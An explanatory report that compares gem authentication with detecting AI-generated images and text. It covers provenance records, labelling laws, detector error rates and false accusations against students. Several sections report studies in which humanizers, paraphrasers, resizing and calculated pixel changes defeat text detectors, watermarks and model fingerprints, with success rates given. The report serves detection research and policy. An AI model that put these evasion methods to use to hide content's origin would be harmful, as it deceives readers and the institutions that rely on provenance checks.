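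The marks described so far identify something as synthetic, treated or AI-generated. A seller who wants to show that a gem is natural can document it from the mine onward. De Beers, for example, runs a digital register called Tracr, in which producers enter rough diamonds and later owners add the polished stones cut from them. The record is weakest at the cutting stage. Cutting changes a stone's shape and weight and may turn one crystal into several gems, so a dishonest cutter could substitute another stone.

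In 2017 Gübelin Gem Lab introduced a physical mark to close this gap for emeralds. A mining company soaks its rough stones in a liquid containing tiny particles with coded DNA, which settle in the cracks and should stay there through cutting and cleaning. A laboratory can later recover a few particles and read the DNA to identify the mine. Because cracks run through an emerald, cutting is less likely to remove this mark than the Ramaura glow, but a stone without cracks could not hold it. The test also depends on the mining company treating only its own stones.

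For photographs, the equivalent is a camera that signs each picture when it is taken. Leica released the first one with built-in C2PA records, the M11-P, in 2023, and several other makers have followed. A signature is more convenient evidence than the sensor noise described earlier because an examiner doesn't need other pictures from the same camera. But it shows only that the camera recorded the image. A photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture would also get a valid signature, though the screen could be revealed if the camera also recorded something like the distance to the subject.

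The signing system can also fail. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to get a valid signature on a picture from another camera. Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof. Most cameras in use don't sign photographs, so a missing signature is no more reason to suspect a photograph than a missing mine record is to suspect a ruby.

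### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-generated or manipulated. People and organizations that use generative AI must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the requirement to label text applies only when there has been no human review or editorial control. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that the review must be genuine and documented, and that someone must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

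These duties began on 2 August 2026. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that a July amendment postponed some of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can choose to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which gives them a recognized way to comply. Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI announced its text marking in October for the EU only.

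California's AI Transparency Act also took effect in August 2026. It requires providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. It does not cover text. Amendments passed in 2025 prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping records of origin, starting in January 2027, and require makers of new cameras and phones to offer signed capture, starting in 2028. The rule for platforms addresses the main practical weakness of metadata, which is that platforms can remove it.

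China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further. Providers must add visible labels to AI content that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell their users what they find. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge labels. The rules only encourage watermarks, although Cao and colleagues describe them as a watermarking mandate. A screenshot removes the required hidden label because it doesn't copy the file's metadata.

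United States gem law makes the seller responsible for disclosure. The Federal Trade Commission's guides govern how a seller describes a synthetic ruby, but they don't require the maker to mark the stone, as the maker of Ramaura rubies did with an additive. If an owner later sells a ruby ring without its paperwork, the disclosure is lost and a gemologist has to examine the stone to determine its origin.

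Both sets of rules leave out minor changes. The gem guides do not require sellers to disclose every treatment, and the EU's marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter what the user supplied. A grammar check should be exempt. Khanna's blurring of a few family pictures probably would be too, although the tool he used marked the photograph anyway.

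## How editing hides AI origin and what it leaves behind

Khanna's edit left an AI watermark on what he said was a real photograph. Editing can also weaken the marks on AI-generated content, often unintentionally. Platforms compress uploaded pictures, and translation replaces the words that a text watermark depends on. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) argues that ordinary editing with a diffusion model can also accidentally destroy an image watermark, presumably because the model redraws the fine detail that holds the mark.

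Some people deliberately remove marks, and others forge them, for instance to make a picture look like the output of another company's model. Forgery is usually harder because it has to lead the examiner to one particular wrong answer, while removal succeeds with any wrong answer. If the only question is whether AI made the picture, there is only one wrong answer, so the two tasks are equivalent.

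### Removing and forging model fingerprints

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 methods of reading model fingerprints in pictures of faces from 12 generators. Each method had to name the generator, which a random guess would get right about 8% of the time. They then altered pictures that a method had attributed correctly and counted how many it got wrong. The calculated attacks changed no pixel by more than 2.5% of the brightness scale, so the changes were invisible.

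The simulated attackers had three levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could see the fingerprinting system and calculate which changes would mislead it most. An attacker with partial knowledge knew only which 12 generators were candidates and had to practise on a substitute system. An attacker with no knowledge made one ordinary edit, such as a slight blur.

Removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods when attackers had full knowledge, and more than half the time against nine when they had partial knowledge. The table gives results for six methods. Where Yao and Juarez tried several attacks on a method, it shows the most successful one.

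| What the method measures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Removal, full knowledge | Removal, partial knowledge | Removal by slight resizing | Forgery, full knowledge | Forgery, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a neural network | 98.5% | 100% | 78.2% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 5.7% |
| Frequencies within small blocks | 94.9% | 100% | 92.7% | 81.2% | 98.9% | 14.0% |
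| Pairs of neighbouring pixel values | 91.0% | 97.5% | 84.8% | 51.4% | 51.6% | 11.3% |
| How quickly the frequencies weaken | 79.0% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 98.6% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Noise residuals | 66.7% | 100% | 9.6% | 5.0% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| Distance from real pictures in pixel values | 63.8% | 91.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% |

The resizing only shrank each picture to 90% of its size and enlarged it again, yet it defeated six of the 14 methods more than half the time. Resizing mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which disturbs the regular patterns that upsampling leaves. Light JPEG compression defeated no method more than 48% of the time, but platforms often compress pictures more heavily. In a March 2026 announcement from the University of Edinburgh, Yao called it "a real wake-up call" that such everyday edits could obscure the evidence.

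Forgery with partial knowledge never succeeded much more than a quarter of the time. But that rate is an average over randomly chosen targets, so someone who wanted to blame a particularly vulnerable model could succeed more often.

More accurate methods of identifying the generator were generally easier to defeat, and none was both accurate and robust against every kind of attacker. The noise residuals that Marra and colleagues introduced for GANs held up well against attackers who could not see the system, but they identified the right generator only two-thirds of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could always remove them.

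These are failures to identify the generator, but a picture attributed to the wrong generator may still be recognizable as AI-generated. Yao and Juarez also used only small pictures (256 pixels square) and apparently trained the systems on unedited ones. Training on edited pictures might have made some methods better at withstanding edits.

### Paraphrased and humanized text

Commercial detectors do very well on unedited text. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 from recent models, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Rewriting makes detection harder even when it isn't meant to hide the text's origin. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarizing or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers lowered the accuracy of trained detectors by 12 to 13 percentage points.

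Humanizers can reduce detection far more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram and GPTZero on AI versions of 642 published abstracts. Gemini 3 Flash either rewrote the abstracts or wrote new ones from the articles. Pangram missed 13% to 19% of the AI versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%, depending on when the original abstracts were published. After the humanizer Undetectable AI rewrote the AI versions, each detector missed at least 96% of them.

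The same company's product did badly in another test. A public leaderboard from October 2026 compared 11 commercial humanizers on 33 AI-written texts, using scores from seven commercial detectors. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, report that the detectors rated Undetectable AI's output only 13% likely to be human on average, compared with 96% for another tool, WriteHuman. The two tests used different texts and detectors, and the humanizer or detector companies may have updated their software in between, so a humanizer's success rate in one test is a poor guide to its success in another. Jabarian and Imas likewise found that one humanizer fooled some detectors much more often than others.

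Humanizers also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and phrases in quotation marks survived the rewriting. Each tool changed or dropped at least one of these items in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample sentences that nobody had said. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. An examiner who has the original can use such changes as evidence of rewriting, but without the original, a wrong number looks like any other mistake.

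Some editing tools leave obvious errors. *DAMAGE*, a Pangram study of 19 humanizers and paraphrasers, found an invented citation in one essay and the meaningless phrase "CGSizeMake pp 18-23" in another. The best tools left nothing so obvious, but when GPT-4o was asked which version was more fluent and coherent, it chose their output over the original only 26% of the time.

Paraphrasing can remove a text watermark as well. In the same study, the researchers generated 1,000 passages of 200 tokens with Google's SynthID-Text watermark. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 66.5% of the original passages but only 1.5% after a paraphrasing model called DIPPER had rewritten them, hardly more than the false-positive rate. Longer passages would have held more of the watermark to begin with, but DIPPER replaced so many word choices that little evidence remained.

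### Paraphrasers leave marks too

A paraphraser is usually a language model, so its output has patterns of its own. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) describes a test in which light paraphrasing by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine research detectors on AI text paraphrased by DIPPER. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, all nine caught less AI text after paraphrasing, but the AUROC of five of them rose. Binoculars' AUROC went from 0.854 to 0.935, while the share of AI text it caught fell from 74% to 68%. Both can happen because paraphrasing made the scores of AI texts more alike. Low-scoring AI texts moved above more of the human ones, which raised the AUROC, while some high-scoring AI texts dropped below the strict threshold.

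The higher AUROC was also misleading because it came from comparing paraphrased AI text with untouched human text. People edit their own writing with software too, so Shill and Nandi gave human texts the same treatment as AI texts. Translating AI text into another language and back raised the AUROC of RADAR, a detector trained against a paraphraser, from 0.921 to 0.956. When they did the same to the human texts, the AUROC fell to 0.554, only slightly better than guessing, because RADAR had mostly been detecting the translation. It now flagged 37% of the human texts, although its threshold was meant to flag 1%.

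Some changes are easy to undo. Invisible characters, which a detector still processes, made one simple probability-based detector flag 98% of human documents, and removing them brought the rate back to 1%. Software cannot reverse a synonym in the same way, because the edited text doesn't show which word was there before. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut the share of AI text that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%, though it barely changed the AUROC of the two trained classifiers, one of which is RADAR. Similarly, invisible characters had no effect on the newer detector in *IdeaLens* (2026) because its software strips them out, while paraphrasing did the most harm.

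### Training detectors on rewritten text

A developer can add humanized text to a detector's training data, but if all the humanized examples began as AI text, the detector may learn only to recognize the humanizer and then mislabel an essay that a person wrote and ran through one. *DAMAGE* therefore humanized both human and AI documents and kept each document's original label. This trained the detector to find signs of whether a person or an AI wrote the text, even after humanizing.

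Humanized text made up only 0.68% of the detector's training data, so the researchers repeated it 18 times. Including every humanizer produced too many false positives, so they kept only the tools whose output read best. They report that the detector then recognized text even from humanizers it had not trained on, and remained fairly robust against a model trained specifically to fool it. In the same study, GPTZero caught 99.7% of AI-generated academic text before humanizing and 60.0% afterwards, with a 5% false-positive rate.

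However, Pangram was testing its own product, and its advantage may not have lasted. Undetectable AI was one of the 19 tools in that January 2025 study, and in the test on abstracts, a later version of Undetectable AI evaded a later version of Pangram almost every time.

RADAR also did poorly against a newer humanizer. Wang and colleagues tested it on 92 passages from US federal agencies that a language model had rewritten and an openly available humanizer had rewritten again. At a 5% false-positive rate, RADAR caught 5% of the humanized passages, no better than flagging texts at random. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, caught 57% with no special training for the task. But at its ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals as AI-generated.

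### Forensic stealth

Someone who strips the watermark from a fake photograph wants people to accept it as an ordinary picture. Developers of watermark removers usually check only that the watermark detector fails and the picture still looks good. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) adds a third requirement, forensic stealth, which means that nobody can tell the treated picture from an ordinary untreated one.

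They define it with a guessing game. An examiner studies many labelled examples of clean pictures and of pictures from a known remover. A coin flip then decides which kind the next picture will be, and the examiner has to say which it is. The examiner's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = 2\left|\Pr(\text{correct}) - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Guessing gives an examiner an advantage of 0, and always being right gives 1. A remover has forensic stealth if no examiner with realistic computing power can get an advantage meaningfully above 0.

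Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six watermark removers. UnMarker adjusts pixels directly. WatermarkAttacker and CtrlRegen+ use a diffusion model to rebuild the picture, while NFPA and Boundary Leakage alter a model's internal version of it. Watermarks in the Sand repaints many small patches. For each remover, they trained a neural network to distinguish its outputs from clean pictures, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%. Every network detected at least 99% of the outputs it was tested on. A single network trained on all six removers detected 97.6%.

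The networks detected the processing whether or not it had removed the watermark. WatermarkAttacker removed the watermark from only two of 186 pictures, but the network for that tool still recognized 99.8% of its outputs. Flux treatment of a synthetic ruby can fail in a similar way when it adds natural-looking "fingerprints" but leaves lead or tungsten in the stone.

The network might also have relied on an accidental difference in file size, since UnMarker's files were larger than the clean ones and size alone gave an AUROC of 0.765. Goonatilake and Ateniese saved all the pictures in an uncompressed format, which made the files the same size. The network's AUROC stayed at 0.9998, so it must have been using the pixels.

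They then checked how often a single picture met all three requirements: no detectable watermark, a close enough match to the original, and no detectable trace of removal. A match was close enough if its score on LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference, was 0.35 or less. They could not run Boundary Leakage themselves, so the table covers five removers, with 150 pictures each.

| Remover | Watermark removed | Close enough to the original | Evaded the removal detector | Met all three |
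|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 succeeded. By the older standard, which ignores the third requirement, UnMarker would have had a perfect score.

None of these removers was designed to evade detection, so Goonatilake and Ateniese also built a search designed to do so. It repainted patches as Watermarks in the Sand does, and used two detectors of its own to choose the versions that looked least like a remover's work. Of its 30 final pictures, 26 had lost their watermarks, but a separate detector flagged all 26. The other four evaded that detector but still had their watermarks.

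### Why fooling one detector is not enough

A picture that gets past one detector can still be easy for another to recognize. Goonatilake and Ateniese took 6,000 pictures from CtrlRegen+ and adjusted each slightly to lower its score on the existing detector. This worked on 99.97% of them. They then trained a new detector of the same design on some of the adjusted pictures, and it separated the remaining adjusted pictures from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

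The adjustments exploited the old detector's particular weaknesses without making the pictures resemble clean ones. They also added a pattern that the new detector could learn. In each of three more rounds, Goonatilake and Ateniese started again from the original outputs and adjusted them to fool the latest detector. No more than 1.4% got past it, and each newly trained detector was again perfect or nearly so. They used only one remover in these tests and did not check whether the adjusted pictures were still free of their watermarks.

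The defender had a large advantage in this experiment because it was given thousands of correctly labelled adjusted pictures. In practice, a platform would first have to notice that its detector was failing and then find enough examples to train a new one. Until then, the old detector would miss nearly all the adjusted pictures, much as routine gem tests at first missed beryllium.

However, a defender may not need many examples. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for each of 23 kinds of processing. With 100 processed pictures of each kind, plus untreated ones for comparison, the detectors caught an average of 83% to 88% of processed pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. Doubling the number of examples added at most about four percentage points.

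Watermark removal is harder to detect when the detector wasn't trained on the remover used. In *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, Evennou and Kijak (2026) independently found that removal leaves traces, using a single detector for four removers. When they left one remover out of the training data, the average AUROC was 0.998 for the others and 0.902 for the one left out. It fell to 0.767 when that remover was DiffPure. Even with DiffPure in the training data, the detector caught only about 25% of its outputs at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. Evennou and Kijak conclude that no current remover is stealthy. That is fair under the strict definition, but a platform that checks millions of pictures and can tolerate very few false alarms would miss most of the pictures DiffPure had processed.

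### Innocent edits

Ordinary compression can hide the traces of watermark removal, just as it hides the marks of generation. Goonatilake and Ateniese found that saving UnMarker's pictures as JPEGs of quality 75 reduced detection from 99.8% to 74.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. When they resized and recompressed pictures to imitate social media platforms, the AUROC fell to 0.766 for UnMarker but stayed above 0.99 for the other five removers. Evennou and Kijak found that their detector still worked well after compression, blurring and resizing.

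The more serious risk is that a detector will flag honest editing as an attempt to hide something. Goonatilake and Ateniese ran harmless versions of five removers' operations, and the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4.0% of the results. Because these edits were milder than the real removal processes, the test does not show whether detectors would flag a photograph that someone had heavily restored with AI. Yang and colleagues did not systematically test recompression by platforms. Twelve of their 23 kinds of processing were conventional changes to an image's signal or geometry, which people may make for many reasons.

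An innocent edit can remove evidence that a picture is AI-generated. Goonatilake and Ateniese point out that cropping and resizing can erase the kind of watermark they studied. Millions of people crop and resize pictures without thinking about watermarks, so correctly detecting these edits doesn't show that someone meant to hide a picture's origin.

With text, an author who asked a model to improve their prose could have been far more likely to face an accusation than one who had a model write everything and then used a humanizer. In the test on abstracts, Gemini also polished human-written abstracts without seeing the articles. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions of abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged more than 4% of the AI versions after humanizing.

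The detectors correctly found a model's wording in the polished abstracts, although a person had conceived and first written the work. The prompt had asked for a rewrite, which goes further than correcting grammar, and neither detector flagged any of the untouched originals from 2013–2015. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends checking drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before deciding whether anyone cheated.

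## Error rates, base rates and uncertain verdicts

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. To work out how many flags are right, the university also needs the base rate, the share of the essays that AI wrote.

| | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 950 | 95 |
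| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Flags that are right | 950 of 1,040 (91%) | 95 of 194 (49%) |

By the likelihood-ratio rule, a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 95 in both cases. But the odds start at 1 to 9 in the first case and 1 to 99 in the second, so a flagged student in the second case is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would bring the share of correct flags in the second case back to about 91%.

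Universities rarely know the base rate. The company Turnitin, whose detector many of them have used, found that 3.5% of submissions in the weeks after its launch contained more than 80% AI-written text, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). If the detector had the error rates in the example, the base rate $p$ would satisfy

$$0.95p + 0.01(1-p) = 0.035$$

This gives a base rate of about 2.7%, at which 72% of the flags would be right. Students presumably use AI more now, so a flag from the same detector would be more likely to be right.

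Washington State University (2026) did a simpler calculation when it cancelled Turnitin's detector. It had run 148,547 assessments through the software in one term, so even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags if people wrote every assessment. This number is an estimate, not a count of accused students.

### How the diamond trade screens stones

Diamond dealers have a similar problem when they check large parcels of small stones for synthetics. Most colourless natural diamonds contain clusters of nitrogen atoms, while makers keep nitrogen out of colourless laboratory-grown diamonds because it turns them yellow. Many screening instruments therefore test for nitrogen, for example by its effect on ultraviolet light. They pass stones that have it and refer the rest for further tests. These include some natural stones, because about 1% of natural diamonds also lack detectable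 nitrogen.

Other instruments check how a diamond glows. Colourless diamonds grown from molten metal at high pressure usually keep glowing blue-green after an ultraviolet lamp goes off. Those grown from a carbon-bearing gas often show growth layers under deep ultraviolet light.

A stone that passes screening can still be partly synthetic. Researchers have grown colourless synthetic diamond on top of natural diamonds. The nitrogen in the natural part let the stones pass standard screening tests, but ultraviolet imaging revealed the added layer.

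The Natural Diamond Council, an industry body that promotes natural diamonds, has independent laboratories test these instruments. According to its page *What is the ASSURE Program?*, a novice operates each instrument on a deliberately difficult set of stones. The programme uses "false positive" for a synthetic or imitation that an instrument passes as a natural diamond. In AI detection, the equivalent error is called a false negative, so the table below avoids both terms.

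The figures are for loose stones in the main test set. Two rows come from the testing laboratory's documents, Bonas' *ASSURE 2.0 Laboratory Report ASDI 500* (2026) and *ASSURE 2.0 Laboratory Report GemTrue Apex* (2026). The others come from the council's summaries, *AMS2*, *Aura v2* and *ASSURE 2.0 Fact Sheet DiamondProof* (2025).

| Instrument | Natural diamonds referred | Synthetics or imitations passed as natural |
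|---|---|---|
| AMS2 | 0.7% | 0% |
| ASDI-500 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Aura v2 | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| DiamondProof | 5.1% | 0% |
| GemTrue Apex (handheld) | 6.9% | 0% |

The zero miss rates for AMS2 and Aura v2 are uncertain because each test set had only 100 synthetic diamonds. An instrument that misses 3% of such stones would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 100. But ordinary synthetics are probably easier to catch than the test stones. A manager at the trade group that ran the first tests in 2019 made this point in JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Detectors Put to the Test*, saying that a 1% miss rate on the test stones does not mean a 1% miss rate in the market.

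Results also depend on the operator. GIA (2019) had its iD100 instrument tested a second time after its staff gave the technician more training. The instrument then referred 3.3% of natural diamonds, and this result replaced the earlier one in the published list. A buyer without that extra training might get worse results.

Suppose a parcel of 10,000 diamonds contains 1% synthetics. At the rates in the table, the ASDI-500 would refer all 100 synthetics and about 158 natural diamonds. Of the referred stones, 39% would be synthetic, which is lower than the essay detector's 49%. But the owner of a natural diamond loses little, because a referral only means the stone needs another test. The laboratory has to examine about 258 stones instead of 10,000.

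The ASDI-500 never labels a stone synthetic, so Bonas lists its accuracy on synthetic diamonds as 0%. An instrument that does use that label can produce more serious errors. In the 2019 tests, the Sherlock Holmes detector identified every synthetic but also labeled 2.5% of natural diamonds synthetic, according to the trade magazine Jeweller. In the same imaginary parcel, about 71% of its "synthetic" verdicts would be wrong.

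### When the evidence does not settle the question

Screening instruments usually have a separate result for doubtful stones. Natural Diamond Council's *ASSURE 2.0 Fact Sheet DiamondSure* (2022) lists "Refer for further tests" as a result that covers natural, synthetic and imitation stones. According to IDEX Online's *De Beers' New Lab Grown Detector Slashes Screening Time*, De Beers' newest screener classifies stones as natural or synthetic, or gives a "refer" result when the test is inconclusive. With the DiamondProof, the user repositions a doubtful loose stone and tests it again, then sends it to a gem laboratory if the result does not change.

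A laboratory can answer one question about a gem and leave another open. GIA's *Lab Notes* (2025) reports that its Bangkok laboratory confirmed a set of 35 pearls as natural saltwater pearls, but that for a few with borderline or unusual features, the mollusc species "could not be determined". The wording on the Burmese ruby's report, "no indications of heating", is also cautious.

More tests can often settle a doubtful case. *Lab Notes* also describes a clean 1.70-carat light blue sapphire that showed neither curved bands nor Plato lines, so microscopy gave no good evidence either way. Short-wave ultraviolet light then produced a banded glow unknown in natural stones. Chemical analysis found very little gallium and an unnaturally large amount of nickel, which supported a synthetic origin. But a few seconds under the lamp had turned the stone yellow, and the gemologists had to return it to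 the client that way because they could not reverse the change.

Laboratories sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Rapaport's *Labs Refute Claims HPHT Escaping Detection* reports that Diamond Services claimed irradiation could hide the afterglow of some synthetic diamonds, letting them escape detection at room temperature. GIA and a De Beers laboratory replied that their instruments still identified the stones. Both sides could be right, because some devices rely on the afterglow and others don't. A natural diamond could also be mistaken for a synthetic. Rapaport's *Natural Diamond’s UV Afterglow Prompts GIA to Check If It’s Synthetic* describes a diamond whose afterglow was as strong as a synthetic's, but GIA's examination of its growth pattern showed that it was natural.

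Two laboratories can also disagree about the same measurements if they have different reference samples or require different amounts of evidence. One may call a borderline stone natural while another declines to decide. They may disagree about a layered stone because they analysed different parts of it.

### Accusations based on a score

Some schools have punished students after a detector flagged their work. In 2023 Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University, received a zero and a warning after Turnitin flagged her coursework, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Detection Tools Are Falsely Accusing Students of Cheating* (2024). The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists her among several students who were reportedly penalized for work they had written themselves.

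Frequent assignments make a false flag more likely. A student who writes 45 summaries in a 15-week term without using AI has a 36% chance of at least one false flag, if the false-positive rate is 1% and the errors are independent. But a student's style doesn't change much from week to week, so the errors probably aren't independent, and a detector may repeatedly flag one honest student and never flag another.

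Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software*. One nursing student was under investigation for six months. Her transcript showed "results withheld", which could have kept her from getting a graduate job. A deputy vice-chancellor called the figures substantially overstated, but said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals.

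That quarter is not the detector's false-positive rate, which depends on how many honest students the detector did not flag. It also doesn't show exactly how many accusations were wrong, because an investigation can drop a correct accusation for lack of proof or uphold a false one.

Publishers have also begun to use detectors. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports for NPR that writers who say editors falsely accused them don't know what caused the positive result. A score without reasons is hard to challenge. The University of Kentucky contrasts AI detectors with plagiarism checkers, which can identify another document with the same words. A gemologist who finds curved striae can likewise photograph them for someone else to check.

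A review of 90 studies, published in October 2026, found that AI detectors varied considerably and sometimes flagged human work. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) describes the review and a February test in which Originality.ai correctly judged 69% of 192 texts and Turnitin 61%. Both did poorly on passages that combined human and AI writing. The article links to a company that offers its own detector, so it may be partly promotional.

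These studies measured different things from Jabarian and Imas's, whose results look much better. Jabarian and Imas used passages that were either fully human or fully AI-generated, while the February test included mixed texts. Its overall accuracy of 61% doesn't separate false accusations from missed AI text, and a university most needs to know that split. The review covered studies from as early as 2020, so some of its evidence probably concerns detectors that nobody should still be using.

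### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Nearly every essay was flagged by at least one detector, and about 20% were flagged by all seven. If the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3% of the essays. Running an essay through several detectors therefore gives less protection against a false verdict than it seems to, because they can all be wrong for the same reason.

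Those detectors are no longer current, and Pangram later avoided such errors in its own test, but concern about bias has continued. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* cites two 2025 studies among the reasons for dropping the tool in September of that year.

The effect of language now seems to depend on the detector. MercoPress describes a study that ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic manuscripts from before and after professional English editing. *Style as a Confound* (2026), which appears to be the same study, found that editing lowered the false-positive rate of the trained classifier MAGE by 10.7 percentage points and that of RADAR by 4.7 points. But most detectors based on word probabilities, including Fast-DetectGPT, rated the edited versions as more likely to be AI-generated.

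The second result makes sense because an editor replaces unusual phrases with conventional ones, which are more predictable to a language model. MAGE may have learned to associate some features of unedited second-language writing with AI. The shifts were generally smaller in texts from after ChatGPT's release. With a detector like MAGE, an honest author could reduce the risk of an accusation by paying for an editor, but the same editing could increase the risk with Fast-DetectGPT. A university should therefore check a detector's false-positive rate on writing like its students' rather than assume the detector is fair to them because another one passed a test.

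### A detector as a first screen

A university could use a detector as diamond dealers use a screener, to choose which essays a person should examine. Fresno State tells its staff to treat a Turnitin report as "a starting point, not a conclusion" and to talk to the student before assuming anything. Turnitin advises against disciplining students based on the score alone. It also hides scores from 1% to 19%, which it considers more likely to mislead.

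A good review could remove most false accusations. In the example with a 1% base rate, if an instructor judged 90% of the 194 flagged essays correctly by looking at drafts and questioning the students, about 86 justified accusations and 10 unjustified ones would remain. That means 90% of the accusations would be right instead of 49%. But if high scores led the instructor to accept half of the false flags, about 50 accusations would be unjustified and only 63% would be right.

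*Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that this second outcome is a serious risk. It says that looking for typical AI phrases, trying other detectors or comparing the essay with the student's earlier work introduces confirmation bias instead of providing an independent check. It also says detector scores do not meet the balance of probabilities, which requires an accusation to be more likely true than false. That claim is too sweeping, because 91% of flags were right in the first example. But a university can rely on such a number only if it has a reasonable estimate of the base rate and knows that the error rates apply to the kind of writing being judged.

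Diamond dealers can turn to a laboratory with better tests than the screener. An instructor has no equivalent test for a finished essay and has to spend time looking for evidence outside it, such as a revision history or the student's ability to explain the argument. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a committee report, concludes that detectors add too little to justify adopting them, and recommends better assignments and conversations with students instead.

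Instructors still suspect students when detectors are banned. After Washington State cancelled Turnitin's tool, a faculty forum post, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, said that staff faced substantial unauthorized AI use with too little support, particularly in online courses. Most people are poor at recognizing AI text, so an instructor who relies on instinct may accuse more innocent students than a good detector would flag.

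A first screen therefore probably does more good than harm if its false-positive rate is very low on writing like the students' own and the reviewer looks for evidence independent of the score. An institution could use the policy cap that Jabarian and Imas propose to set its threshold. It should also leave grades and transcripts unchanged until the review ends, because months under investigation can harm a student whom the university eventually clears.

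## Whether removable marks make detection a losing race

Pessimists about detection argue that error rates will get worse whatever developers do, because AI output is becoming more like human work and anyone who wants to hide its origin can find out which marks detectors look for. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses the growing similarity between AI and human text to derive a mathematical limit on how well any detector can perform.

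### A limit on every detector

Suppose that human writers and an AI model are two sources, each of which produces any given text with some probability. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts:

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_A \left|M(A) - H(A)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|M(x) - H(x)\right|$$

Here $M(A)$ is the probability that a text from the model belongs to the set $A$, and $H(A)$ is the same probability for a human text. If 60% of AI essays and 10% of human essays contain a certain phrase, TV is at least 0.5. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when no text could come from both.

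The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. Its ROC curve therefore has to stay on or below the line TPR = FPR + TV. The area under that line, cut off at 100%, gives the limit:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at a 1% FPR |
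|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.9, a detector's AUROC can be as high as 0.995, but any detector with a 1% false-positive rate still misses at least 9% of AI text. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector can avoid all errors only if people and models could never produce the same text. Short texts fail this condition, since people and models both write "Thank you for your email".

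### Is AI text getting closer to human text?

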